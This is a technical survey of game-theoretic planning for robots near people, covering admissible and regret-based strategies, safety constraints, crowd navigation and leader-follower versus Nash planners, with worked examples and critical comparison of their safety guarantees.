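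For worst-case strategies, the faster version was at least ten times as fast as listing every state. For least-regret strategies, the older method needed more than 15 gigabytes of memory for four movable objects, while the new one handled six with about 1.1 gigabytes. A real robot arm also spelled "ARIA LAB" with five movable boxes while a person helped by moving the "R". Computing time still grows exponentially with the number of objects, so the method cannot yet handle a cluttered workbench.

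The formula can be a bottleneck too. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) gives an upper bound on the automaton's size, which grows like 2^(2ⁿ), where n is roughly the number of parts in the formula. Five parts could mean more than four billion states, although most formulas need far fewer. An on-the-fly method builds the automaton while solving the game, so it can skip parts that don't affect the answer. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) extends this approach to robots that can't observe everything, for example because a person's arm hides a block. The robot needs a strategy that works for every possibility consistent with what it has seen.

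Cao and colleagues study tasks in which a robot can't guarantee that it will meet every goal. Suppose a robot would like to visit five rooms. One path certainly leads to Room 1. On another, something outside the robot's control determines whether it can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. If the designer counts only the specific rooms that the robot can guarantee in advance, the robot should go to Room 1. If the designer values the number of rooms visited, the robot should take the second path, because it will reach two rooms either way.

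### Leaving the robot several options

A winning strategy usually fixes one action for each situation, which can create needless conflict. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot and a person who take turns placing or removing blocks on a three-by-three grid. The robot must repeatedly reach an arrangement with at least four occupied squares, no two of them side by side, and the person wants to fill a diagonal. If the robot insists on using the middle square of each edge, they can undo each other's work forever. If it instead uses the person's diagonal and adds a block in another corner, both succeed.

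Their planner is permissive, meaning it gives the robot rules that many strategies satisfy. The rules forbid some actions, allow others only a finite number of times, and require the robot to keep trying certain actions if the chance keeps coming up. The robot chooses at random within these rules, so if one approach keeps failing, it eventually tries another.

The planner also computes rules for the person. If the person breaks the rules about repeated actions more often than a chosen threshold, the robot asks for a different move. It always warns the person against moves that would make its task impossible. These moves are called "unsafe", but the word refers to the task, not to injury.

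Computing the rules took about six seconds for the block game, which had roughly 7,000 states, and about three minutes for a simulated kitchen with 68,000 states, in which a robot and a simulated person repeatedly made soup. When both had the same recipe, the robot never needed to ask for help. When no soup could satisfy both recipes, a threshold of 7% led them to take turns, and each recipe accounted for about half of the soups. When some soups could satisfy both, frequent requests raised joint success to as much as 95%.

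This guarantee is weaker than a winning strategy's because it holds only if the person eventually does what the robot asks. The kitchen experiments can't test whether people would do so, since a computer program played the person.

### Learning the task from demonstrations

Writing a correct formula takes expertise. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) instead learn the automaton from demonstrations. Their software arranges the demonstrated sequences in a tree and merges similar branches. It treats more frequent sequences as the ones the demonstrator prefers.

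Merging too much can erase safety rules. In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a charging station without crossing lava, and had to dry off after entering water before it charged. When set to merge aggressively, the software learned from five demonstrations only that the robot should reach a charging station. To prevent this, Watanabe and colleagues have the designer write the safety rules separately. The software then merges two branches only if they are at the same point in the automaton for those rules. This ensures that the learned task never permits a violation of the written rules, but it doesn't protect any rule the designer forgets.

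Their robot then computes winning strategies with different trade-offs between its costs and the demonstrator's preferences. In one experiment, a robot arm mixed a cocktail while a person borrowed bottles. One strategy guaranteed less movement, and another followed the preferred pouring order more closely. In one run, the robot moved a bottle closer in advance so that it would have less distance to travel if the person borrowed another.

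The guarantee applied only if the person never borrowed the same bottle twice, never took a bottle while the robot was holding one, and returned each borrowed bottle within two robot steps.

A robot can also cause an assumption to fail. Many specifications have the form "if the assumptions hold, the robot achieves its goal", which is true whenever an assumption fails. If a specification assumes that the person will return a bottle, a robot could satisfy the specification by blocking the place where the bottle belongs, without making the drink.

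Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, found related failures when the uncertainty was whether the robot's own actions would succeed. Under one way of writing the assumptions about retries, some formally winning strategies entered loops from which they could never reach the designer's goal. Their software therefore checks each computed strategy for such loops, dead ends, and violations of the rules for starting actions and handling their results. If it confirms a problem, it does not turn the strategy into a working controller.

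## Admissible strategies for tasks that cannot be guaranteed

A robot arm has no winning strategy for picking up a bin if a person at the same bench can always move the bin just before the gripper closes. A planner that accepts only winning strategies would leave the arm idle, even though most people would probably let it take the bin.

In *Beyond Winning Strategies*, Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024) propose a weaker requirement, under which the robot may use any strategy that no other strategy clearly improves on. They make no assumptions about what the person wants or whether the person acts rationally.

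### Dominated and admissible strategies

As before, Val(σ, τ) is the robot's total energy cost, which is infinite if it never finishes. A strategy σ′ dominates σ if

Val(σ′, τ) ≤ Val(σ, τ) for every τ, and Val(σ′, τ) < Val(σ, τ) for at least one τ

A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. If the machine never reaches for the bin, its cost is infinite whatever the person does. If it does reach for the bin, its cost is finite when the person leaves the bin alone and no higher otherwise. Never reaching is therefore dominated, and so it is not admissible.

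Muvvala and colleagues divide the states of a game into three regions. For each state they compute the lowest cost the robot could achieve if the person helped as much as possible, and the lowest cost it can guarantee if the person obstructs it.

| Region | Lowest cost with a helpful person | Lowest guaranteed cost | Can the robot finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | Finite | Finite | Yes, whatever the person does |
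| Pending | Finite | Infinite | Only if the person lets it |
| Losing | Infinite | Infinite | No, even with help |

The bin task starts in the pending region. A small game from the same paper starts in the winning region and shows that winning and admissible strategies differ. The robot first uses 1 unit to enter one of two branches.

In one branch, the robot is certain to finish. It can use a fixed 9 units, or use 1 unit and let the person decide whether the rest takes 1 or 8. In the other branch, the person can either let the robot finish without using any more units or send it around a loop that uses another unit each lap. The person can keep the robot in the loop forever.

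| Strategy | Cost if the person helps | Cost if the person obstructs | Winning? | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 10 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Flexible price | 3 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Loop | 1 | Infinite | No | Yes |

The flexible price dominates the fixed price because it never costs more and sometimes costs less. The loop is admissible even though it may never end, because neither of the other strategies can match its cost of 1 when the person is helpful.

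### How to test whether a strategy is admissible

A computer can't compare a strategy with every alternative against every possible person. Muvvala and colleagues prove a theorem that replaces these comparisons with a check at each of the robot's turns.

The theorem relies on a person being able to respond differently to different actions. Suppose two strategies agree up to some point and then choose different actions. Some possible person would respond to the first action in the way that leads to the worst outcome, and to the second in the way that leads to the best. The first strategy can therefore dominate the second only if its worst outcome is at least as good as the second's best outcome.

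Let h be the history of the game so far, and let g(h) be the lowest total cost the robot can still guarantee. A strategy is admissible exactly when, at each of the robot's turns that it can reach, one of these conditions holds:

- its best-case cost is below g(h)
- it costs exactly g(h) whatever the person does, and no strategy with the same guarantee has a lower best-case cost

When the robot must choose between the fixed and flexible prices, g(h) is 10. The fixed price fails the first condition because its best case is also 10. It fails the second condition because the flexible price has the same guarantee and a best case of 3. The loop passes at the start because its best case of 1 is below 10. Once the robot is in the loop, it can't guarantee anything, so g(h) is infinite and any finite best case passes.

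The theorem also explains why an admissible strategy always exists. At every turn, the robot can choose the action with the lowest worst-case cost and break ties by the lowest best-case cost. If the resulting best-case cost is below g(h), the first condition holds, and if it equals g(h), the second holds. Muvvala and colleagues call such strategies "worst-case cooperative optimal"; this report calls them "guarantee-first". They prove that at least one guarantee-first strategy needs no memory.

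Not every bad strategy has an admissible replacement. Basset, Jecker and colleagues point out in *Beyond admissibility* (2018) that in graph games with numerical payoffs, a strategy may be neither admissible nor dominated by an admissible one. They therefore study chains of strategies in which each dominates the one before.

Other admissible strategies do need memory. In one example, two routes lead to the same state, where the robot chooses between two actions. On one route, the robot gives up a guaranteed total cost of 6. It must then choose the action whose best case is below 6, because the other action cannot improve on that guarantee. On the other route, it gives up no guarantee that good and both actions are admissible, so the robot has to remember which route it took.

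To find every admissible strategy within an energy budget, the computer unfolds the game into a tree, much as it does for regret. Along each branch, it compares the best case of every available action with the lowest guarantee the robot has passed up so far. For a fixed budget, the computing time grows polynomially with the size of the game.

The theorem also shows that admissibility is a weak requirement in the pending region. No strategy can guarantee finishing the task there, so a strategy is admissible as long as it always leaves some possibility of finishing. Waiting a hundred turns before reaching for the bin is still admissible, because some conceivable person would cooperate only after a wait of that length.

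In the winning region, an admissible strategy can give up a guaranteed cost of 10 for a possible cost of 1. The definition of admissibility doesn't use probabilities, so this is true even if only one person in a million would help.

An admissible strategy can give up a guarantee here because admissibility takes energy into account. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) describes "best-effort" strategies, which are also defined by dominance but are compared only by whether the robot achieves its goal. If a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. The strategy that uses a fixed amount of energy would therefore qualify despite the energy it wastes, while the loop would not.

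### Keeping a guarantee when one is available

To limit the optimism, Muvvala and colleagues define an admissible winning strategy as an admissible strategy that guarantees completion from every point where that is possible. A robot using such a strategy never moves from the winning region to the pending region. In the small game, only the flexible price qualifies. Admissible winning strategies always exist, because every guarantee-first strategy is one. Despite the name, they do not guarantee completion if the game starts in the pending region, because the person can still prevent the robot from finishing.

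Muvvala and colleagues illustrate the difference on a grid where a robot and another player take turns moving one square. The robot must reach a goal square without meeting the other player, and neither may enter lava squares. Each robot move costs 1 unit.

From one starting position, the robot needs a budget of 12 to guarantee reaching the goal. Its winning strategy at that budget is admissible and takes the long way around, but other admissible strategies don't always take that route. With a budget of 5, all its admissible strategies depend on the other player's cooperation.

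From a second position, an admissible strategy may send the robot west, which gives up its guarantee, or north, which keeps it. The admissible winning strategy sends the robot north and along a shorter path if the other player stays out of the way. A best-effort strategy could still send it along the longer path in that case, since both paths reach the goal.

The paper also returns to the arch-building task, this time with a person who can put any block back where it started, so no budget can guarantee an arch. Each robot action costs 1 unit, except carrying a cylinder, which costs 2. With a budget of 13, the admissible strategies keep trying to build the arch with either a box or a cylinder on top, while the guarantee-first strategies always use a box, which costs less to carry.

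Moving a block takes four actions: reaching it, grasping it, carrying it and releasing it. If all three blocks have to be moved, building the arch without disturbance uses 12 units of the budget with a box on top and 13 with the cylinder. The remainder is too small for the robot to move even one block a second time.

Muvvala and colleagues call for more risk-averse strategies and suggest admissible winning strategies that also minimise regret. In the small game, the fixed and flexible prices both have a largest regret of 9, because the robot may pay 10 when the person would have let it out of the loop for 1. The loop's largest regret is infinite, so minimising regret rules it out. Admissibility rules out the fixed price, leaving only the flexible price. But every strategy has infinite regret in the pending region, so this proposal would not limit the robot's risks there.

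### The three-level rule

*Admissibility Over Winning*, by Muvvala and Lahijanian, proposes a rule for choosing among the many admissible strategies in the pending region. The robot uses the first of these levels that is available:

1. **Winning.** If the robot can guarantee completion, it uses a guarantee-first strategy.
2. **Safe.** If it can't, it looks for a strategy that never enters a losing state, whatever the person does, and still leaves a way to finish.
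3. **Hopeful.** If no such strategy exists, it assumes that the person won't make the moves that lead to losing states. It then plans for the worst of the person's remaining moves.

For the safe level, the computer starts with every state that is not losing. It removes states where, on the robot's turn, no action stays within the set, and states where, on the person's turn, some action leaves it. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. Among the actions that stay within the final set, it keeps those that bring the robot closer to finishing, measured by the best-case cost.

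Both requirements are necessary. In one version of the arch task, the robot can be sure of avoiding a losing state only by doing nothing. But a robot that always does nothing never builds the arch, so this strategy is not admissible. No strategy then qualifies at the safe level, and the robot moves on to the hopeful level.

The main test is a pick-and-place task with three objects and two areas where a person can move them. The robot has to dry one object, B1, at either of two places and then arrange it with one of the others. The person can move B1 out of the robot's reach, which would make the task impossible.

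The robot therefore starts at the hopeful level and reaches for B1. Once it has grasped B1, a safe strategy exists. The robot carries B1 to the drying place in the other area, away from the unreachable spot, and then looks for a chance to finish. The person can still delay the robot forever but can no longer make the task impossible. The hopeful level also allows a less sensible opening, in which the robot goes to a different object and relies on the person to move B1 to a drying place.

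The game had 11,272 states, or 22,545 when combined with the task formula. Computing the guarantee-first strategy took an average of 13.77 seconds over ten runs, compared with 24.48 for the fully cooperative strategy, 0.29 for the safe strategy and 13.52 for the hopeful strategy. Computing all four in sequence would take about 52 seconds, which is practical before a task begins but too slow if the task changes while a person is waiting.

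Muvvala and Lahijanian also applied the rule to tic-tac-toe. When the task is to win or draw, the robot can guarantee success, and among the moves that do so it prefers those that could win quickly. When the task is to win, a draw counts as failure and the robot has to rely on the opponent's mistakes. If the opponent also moves first, the rule allows almost every reply. The wording of the task therefore affects how much risk the robot takes.

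The paper warns that the hopeful level can lead to overly optimistic behaviour, but it leaves this problem to future work. Gitelson and colleagues object that earlier admissibility methods commit the robot to a strategy computed in advance. Their robot warns people against much the same moves that the hopeful level assumes people won't make.

### What the method does about injuries

The University of Colorado Boulder, where the three researchers work, has publicised the research as a safety advance. According to the university's *Robot regret*, a robot with an admissible strategy does as much of its task as possible while "minimizing any harm, including to a human". The American Society of Mechanical Engineers repeats the claim in its article *Making Robot-Human Interactions Safer*.

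In the two papers, the payoff is the energy the robot uses, and the person's actions add nothing to it. An injury affects the result only if the designer's task formula forbids it. If two strategies always use the same energy, neither dominates the other, even if one swings the arm close to the person's head. If the route past the head always uses 4 units and a detour always uses 5, the shorter route dominates the detour, so admissibility rules out the more careful strategy.

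Both articles also present regret as part of the new work, but *Beyond Winning Strategies* mentions regret-minimising admissible strategies only as a future direction. The ASME article describes a robot that first gives the person a chance to cooperate and later finishes alone, which closely matches the behaviour in the earlier robot-arm trials based on regret. The experiments in the two admissibility papers illustrate strategies and report game sizes and computing times, but they don't measure contact forces or how close the robot came to a person.

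The ASME article motivates the research with a 2023 accident in South Korea, in which a robot arm at a vegetable-packing plant killed a worker by grabbing them and pressing them against a conveyor belt. A game whose states record only the positions of objects and the gripper cannot represent this accident.

A designer can add such a state and write "never strike the person" into the task. Any strike then makes the task impossible to complete and so leads to a losing state. This helps, but it doesn't make every admissible strategy safe.

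An admissible strategy can risk harm even when the robot could guarantee avoiding it. In an example from the appendix to *Beyond Winning Strategies*, a robot has to place a box without letting it end up at a forbidden location. The robot can guarantee success by using a place that a person nearby can't reach, but this takes more energy. An admissible strategy may instead use the shared area, where the person can cause the robot to violate the rule. If the forbidden outcome were an injury, the robot would be risking it to save energy. An admissible winning strategy would use the place out of the person's reach.

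In a simplified example of the same problem, a robot has to fetch a part and must choose a route once, before it moves. A shortcut costs 2 units but will injure the person if they reach in. A detour costs 6 units and can't injure anyone. In a second version of the task, something blocks the detour, so the robot can only take the shortcut or stand still forever. The table lists what each rule allows.

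| Rule | Shortcut or detour | Shortcut or standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible, task does not mention injury | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Admissible, task forbids injury | Shortcut or detour | Shortcut |
| Three-level rule, task forbids injury | Detour | Shortcut |
| Separate hard safety constraint | Detour | Standing still |

Under the three-level rule, the robot takes the detour when it is available because the detour guarantees both the task and the person's safety. Without the detour, the robot takes the shortcut. Standing still would certainly prevent an injury but could never complete the task, so the robot falls back to the hopeful level, which rests on the assumption that the person won't reach in. Because the rule doesn't use probabilities, the robot makes the same choice whether one person in a million reaches in or one in two.

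The problem arises because failing to fetch the part and injuring the person both have an infinite cost. Under this payoff, standing still is no better than an injury, while the shortcut offers a chance of success. Taking that chance is reasonable when the worst outcome is a block the robot can't reach, but when it is an injury, the hopeful level in effect puts the task ahead of safety.

The rule gives no protection in a losing state, where every action is admissible. In the pick-and-place task, the person could cause such a state by moving B1 out of reach before the robot grasps it. Even if the task also forbade striking the person, the rule would no longer discourage a strike, because the task has already failed and the rule doesn't distinguish between worse and milder failures. For the same reason, after an injury it would treat releasing a trapped hand and continuing to press on it as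 equally acceptable. A real robot might have an emergency stop, but that would be separate from the strategy.

### Putting safety before the task

A designer can avoid this by making safety a separate constraint. The computer first ignores the task and finds the largest set of states that meets three conditions:

- no state in the set is an injury
- on the robot's turn, at least one action stays in the set
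- on the person's turn, every action stays in the set

It then removes every robot action that leaves this set and compares only the remaining strategies. This is the failure-set approach from the avoidance games, applied to a task graph.

The safety constraint removes unsafe strategies from the robot's strategy set, so an unsafe shortcut can no longer dominate a safe detour. Standing still becomes admissible if no safe strategy can finish the task. The robot can still hope that the person won't make a move that would spoil the task, such as taking a block away, but it can't rely on such hope when the move would lead to an injury. The constraint still applies if the task becomes impossible.

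If the starting state is in the safe set, the restricted game is another finite game of the same kind, so the existence theorem still applies and the robot has an admissible strategy among the safe ones. If the starting state is outside the set, the person could force an injury whatever the robot does. The designer then has to change the workspace or the robot, or justify a narrower model of what the person might do.

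De Giacomo and colleagues offer another way to give one objective priority. Their method takes a list of increasingly demanding goals, guarantees as many as possible, and pursues the rest if circumstances allow. In their example, the easier goal is to clean room A, and the harder one is to clean room A and deliver package B.

For a robot near people, the easier goal could be "never injure anyone" and the harder one "never injure anyone and finish the task". If the robot can guarantee the easier goal, it won't give up that guarantee for a chance at the harder one, so it would stand still if the detour were blocked. But if it can't guarantee even the easier goal, the method again relies on a favourable response from the person. The method adds little computation, since the added amount grows only with the square of the number of goals.

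Even with this constraint on the graph, the robot needs a safety filter during each movement, because a hand can enter the arm's path before the next state begins. Gitelson and colleagues describe systems that carry out the logical plan through such a filter.

Adding such a filter can also change the task game. If the arm stops whenever a hand is too close, a person can keep it stopped indefinitely by holding a hand beside the block. The robot may then need the person's cooperation to finish a task that it could previously guarantee.

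## Games in which the person has goals of their own

Once a space is crowded enough, the planner of a robot that only keeps out of people's way classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive moves, although people walk through the same crowd without trouble. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

Uncertainty is part of the cause. If a planner assumes that people will roughly keep their current speed and heading, the area where each person might be grows with every second of prediction, and these areas soon fill the room. But *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that even perfect prediction would not solve the problem. If a robot knew that several people were about to walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, it would still find no gap between them. As more people enter a fixed space,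 even the best path gets steadily worse. In one cafeteria run, a robot that did not expect people to make room hit a wall while trying to get out of their way.

People get through crowds by making room for one another. Trautman rejects planners that predict how people will respond to each path the robot might take and then choose the path that suits the robot best. The objection is that these planners assume the robot has full control over the crowd, and a robot that expects everyone to give way is dangerous.

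Trautman's planner instead predicts all the paths together, including the robot's own. It starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every time step:

1 − a · exp(−d²/2s²)

Here d is the distance between the two, s sets how much space they keep, and a is between 0.9 and 0.99. If a is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths meet and close to 1 when they are far apart. The robot follows its own path from the most probable combination of paths. If someone keeps walking straight at it, the new observations gradually outweigh the robot's expectation that the person will cooperate, and the robot goes around them.

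Trautman tested the method over 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during peak hours. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as people steering the robot remotely. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as that version. *Frozone* (2020) describes a method meant to reduce freezing without assuming that people cooperate, in crowds of up to one person per square metre.

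### A cost function for each player

A general-sum dynamic game predicts how people move together, as Trautman's planner does, but it also gives each person a payoff of their own. Payoffs in this section are costs, so lower is better, except in the crossing game, where they are rewards.

The state x contains the position and speed of both players and changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, u_R, u_H)

where u_R is the robot's action and u_H is the person's. Each player has a separate cost, J_R or J_H, which might add up the remaining distance to a goal and the effort of speeding up or turning. A shared constraint connects them: at every step, the distance between the two must be at least some minimum. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower their own cost by changing alone without breaking a constraint.

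Because the constraint applies to both players, the model assumes that the person will also avoid collisions. This assumption is far more optimistic than the one in the avoidance games, where the person is an adversary, and it lets the robot find a way through.

Suppose a robot and a worker meet head-on in a corridor and have to move apart by a total of 1 metre to pass. The robot moves r metres to its right at a cost of r², and the worker moves w metres to their right at a cost of w². The shared constraint is r + w ≥ 1. If the robot moves 30 centimetres and the worker 70, neither can move less without breaking the constraint, so this is an equilibrium. Every other way of dividing the metre between them is also an equilibrium.

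Many planners replace the constraint with a penalty for coming too close, which is easier to compute with. If each player in the corridor also faces a penalty of 10(1 − r − w)² for missing clearance, only one Nash equilibrium remains. In it, both players move about 48 centimetres, and the clearance is 5 centimetres short because the penalty lets them give up some safety distance to move less.

### Planning as the leader

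*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) models a self-driving car as the leader and a human driver as the follower. The planner needs the current state, a model of how both cars move, and a payoff function for each player. The researchers learn the driver's payoffs through inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for payoffs that would make recorded driving close to optimal.

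The planner then solves one optimisation inside another. Written as costs, they are

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that minimises J_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that minimises J_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

In each iteration, the computer takes a candidate plan for the car and finds the driver's best response. It works out how a small change in the plan would alter both that response and the car's cost, and uses this to adjust the plan. The output is a plan for the car and a prediction of what the driver will do. The car carries out the start of the plan, and then the computer repeats the calculation.

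In the corridor game with the penalty, the worker's best response is w = (10/11)(1 − r). The worker moves about 0.9 centimetres more for every centimetre less that the robot moves. A robot that chooses first takes this into account.

| Who commits first | Robot moves | Worker moves | Missing clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (Nash equilibrium) | 48 cm | 48 cm | 5 cm |
| Robot | 8 cm | 84 cm | 8 cm |
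| Worker | 84 cm | 8 cm | 8 cm |

The car that Sadigh and colleagues designed similarly merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes so that they would move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals. A later paper, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), reports that this kind of planning is more efficient than treating the person as a moving obstacle. In that study, the car also inched forward at an intersection to find out whether the driver would let it through.

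*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) explains that the main simplification is to assume the person only responds to the robot's plan and does not try to influence it, so the computer does not have to solve a full two-player game. But as *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) acknowledges, people and robots act at the same time, so a driver cannot respond to a plan that the car has not yet revealed. Dai, Bae and Isele (2023), in *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, object that such models treat drivers as fully accommodating and able to predict the car accurately. They also criticise Nash models, which usually assume that people always respond optimally.

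### Solving for a Nash equilibrium

A Nash planner gives neither player the first move. Finding an exact equilibrium is usually impractical when several players move continuously, but if the motion is linear and every cost is quadratic, a computer can solve the game quickly by working backwards from the last time step. *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) uses such games to approximate harder ones.

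Their method starts with the current state, a model of the motion, a cost function and a rough initial strategy for each player, and a time horizon. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Simulate the paths that the current strategies produce.
2. Approximate the motion near those paths as linear and each player's cost as quadratic.
3. Solve the simplified game for a Nash equilibrium.
4. Move each strategy a small step towards that solution.

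The last step is small because the approximation is accurate only near the simulated paths. The new strategy for player i is

uᵢ = ûᵢ − Pᵢ(x − x̂) − ηcᵢ

Here x̂ and ûᵢ are the simulated state and action, and Pᵢ determines how the player reacts when the actual state differs from x̂. The term cᵢ is the correction from the simplified game, and η is the step size, for example 0.01. The computer repeats the steps until the paths stop changing. The output is a feedback strategy for every player, and the robot uses its own.

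Fridovich-Keil and colleagues could not prove that the method always converges. Even when it does, it finds an equilibrium of the final approximation, which may not be an equilibrium of the original game.

In one test, three simulated people tried to swap places in a narrow hallway while staying 1 metre apart. Of 500 random starting strategies, six did not settle and had to be replaced. Another five led to paths that brought people within half a metre of each other. Nearly all the rest fell into three groups, which differed in who made room for whom.

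The researchers also ran the planner on a small wheeled robot crossing a room with two people. The robot planned ten seconds ahead and updated its plan every quarter of a second, and each calculation took less than 50 milliseconds. When one participant unexpectedly turned sharply, the robot changed its path and kept its distance. The test was a proof of concept, and cameras in the room tracked everyone's position. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues note that the robot may be less cautious than one with a conventional planner, because its model assumes that everyone wants to avoid a collision.

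### Planners from 2025 and 2026

Newer planners handle harder games. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids linear approximations. It searches combinations of the players' possible paths, and a second search discards any combination in which one player could do better by changing only their own path. The method provably finds Nash equilibria and takes a few seconds on an ordinary computer, which is still slow for a robot that must replan several times a second.

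*Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) tests a faster solver on four small racing cars. The planner computed 20 steps ahead, typically in less than 130 milliseconds, and a separate controller kept each car on its planned path. The cars overtook one another and raced side by side on a tight track without hitting the walls or each other.

*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Kataria, Yan and Liu, 2026) compares Nash and leader-follower controllers on one-tenth-scale cars at an intersection. A hundred times a second, each controller chooses an acceleration from a short list, assuming that both cars will keep their accelerations constant for 1.5 seconds. The slowest calculation took 0.76 milliseconds, well within the 10 available.

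When one car was the leader and the other the follower, the leader went first. When the other car ignored the game and drove on at constant speed, the test car gave way, even when it was the leader. When the other car approached fast and then braked, the test car went ahead if it was the leader but stayed where it was if it used the Nash or follower controller.

These results suggest that computing time is no longer the main obstacle in small games. None of the vehicle tests included a person, so they provide no evidence about how people would respond.

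### What the leader gains

In the crossing game, if the machine commits first, it goes and the worker yields. The machine then gets 2 points more, and the worker 2 points fewer, than if the worker had gone first.

But suppose a share e of workers do not notice the commitment and keep walking. Going is then worth 1 − 101e on average, while yielding is still worth −1, so the machine goes as long as e is below about 2%. If e is 1.5%, the machine goes every time and hits about one worker in 67.

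A designer can rule this out by allowing the machine only those actions that are safe whatever the person does. In the table, going can cause a collision, so the machine must yield. The worker's best response is then to go, so the machine loses its advantage.

On a real floor, the robot can keep moving as long as it can still stop in time. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot in the earlier examples needs 0.525 metres and 0.6 seconds to stop. When it gets that close to the worker's path, it may continue only if the worker is at least 0.96 metres from the robot's path, since a worker can walk that far in 0.6 seconds. A worker who would reach the crossing at the same moment as the robot is only about half a metre away, so the robot has to brake. The robot can go first if the worker slowed down earlier because it was coming, but a worker who knows the rule has no reason to slow down.

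Pandya and colleagues use the same principle for robot arms. Their planner influences the person only when it expects to have a safe backup action. The collision rate was 1.8% with simulated people who never changed their target and 1.9% with those who could be influenced. The robot's safety therefore did not depend on influencing people, although the remaining collisions show that the learned backup was imperfect.

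*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* defends letting a car influence human drivers because drivers already influence one another, for example by edging into a lane until someone makes room, and because a car could use this influence to make outcomes safer. However, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, cite evidence that leader-follower planning can make the leader undesirably aggressive.

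A reasonable test of a machine's action is whether it could harm someone who does not respond to it. A car that backs up to let a driver go first passes if nothing is behind it, because the worst result is a short delay. A car fails if it merges into a gap that is safe only if the driver brakes. Blocking two lanes could pass and still be objectionable, since it can delay other people for the car's benefit.

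### Dividing responsibility for avoidance

In *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility*, Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025) let the designer decide how much of the avoidance the robot takes on. In their example, a person and a robot carry opposite ends of a 3-metre load and have to keep the right distance apart while steering the whole load around obstacles.

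For each player i, the planner combines the costs and constraints in one expression:

Lᵢ = Jᵢ + μᵢhᵢ + λᵢgᵢ + σᵢs

Here hᵢ = 0 represents the player's equations of motion, gᵢ ≤ 0 the limits on the player's own speed and acceleration, and s ≤ 0 the shared constraints. The multipliers μᵢ, λᵢ and σᵢ act as prices on these constraints. At an equilibrium, four conditions hold for each player:

- no small change in the player's own plan reduces Lᵢ, so its gradient with respect to that plan is zero
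- hᵢ = 0
- gᵢ ≤ 0, λᵢ ≥ 0 and λᵢgᵢ = 0
- s ≤ 0, σᵢ ≥ 0 and σᵢs = 0

The last two conditions mean that a constraint's Lagrange multiplier can be nonzero only when the players are exactly at the constraint's limit. Around obstacles, the conditions rule out only improvements from small changes to a player's path, so a player might still do better by passing an obstacle on the other side.

Most methods give both players the same Lagrange multiplier for a shared constraint. Pustilnik and Borrelli instead divide a multiplier σ between the players, with σ_H = ασ for the person and σ_R = (1 − α)σ for the robot, where α is between 0 and 1.

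The corridor game with the hard constraint shows the effect. The shared constraint is s = 1 − r − w, and the first condition gives 2w = ασ for the worker and 2r = (1 − α)σ for the robot. Since r + w = 1, σ must be 2, so w = α and r = 1 − α. If the two multipliers are equal, α is 0.5 and each moves 50 centimetres. If α is 0.05, the worker moves 5 centimetres and the robot moves 95.

Pustilnik and Borrelli tested this in simulation, with 200 trials for each value of α. The simulated person followed a set path with random variations and never reacted to the robot. The planner's horizon was one second.

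| α (person's share) | Trials that avoided the obstacle | Robot's average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75% | 3.76 m/s² |
| 0.1 | 73% | 3.77 m/s² |
| 0.3 | 71.5% | 3.98 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 59.5% | 4.07 m/s² |

A robot that expected less help reacted earlier, which also reduced its total effort. The small differences among the first three rows could be due to chance, but the gap between 75% and 59.5% is too large to be. Even the best setting failed in a quarter of the trials, so a small α does not replace a safety filter.

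### When the players follow different equilibria

Each value of α gives a different equilibrium, and the person and the robot may not choose the same one. Suppose the robot in the corridor plans for equal shares and moves 50 centimetres, while the worker expects it to do nearly everything and moves 5. Each is following an equilibrium, but together they are 45 centimetres short. They can also disagree about which side to pass on. If the robot moves to its right and the worker to their left, they remain face to face.

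The crossing game has the same problem. If the machine acts on the equilibrium in which it goes first and the worker acts on the one in which the worker goes first, they collide. If each waits for the other, neither moves. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but this guarantees nothing when the two players follow different equilibria.

Kataria and colleagues produced both outcomes with their model cars. Two cars programmed as leaders collided, and two programmed as followers stopped. Two cars with Nash controllers and identical starting positions also stopped and stayed there.

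The paper describes the case with two leaders as safe in simulation and attributes the real collision to sensor errors. But the smallest distance it reports between the centres of the simulated cars is 2.3 centimetres, which would mean that they overlapped. The conflicting roles may therefore have been enough to cause the real collision, even with perfect sensors.

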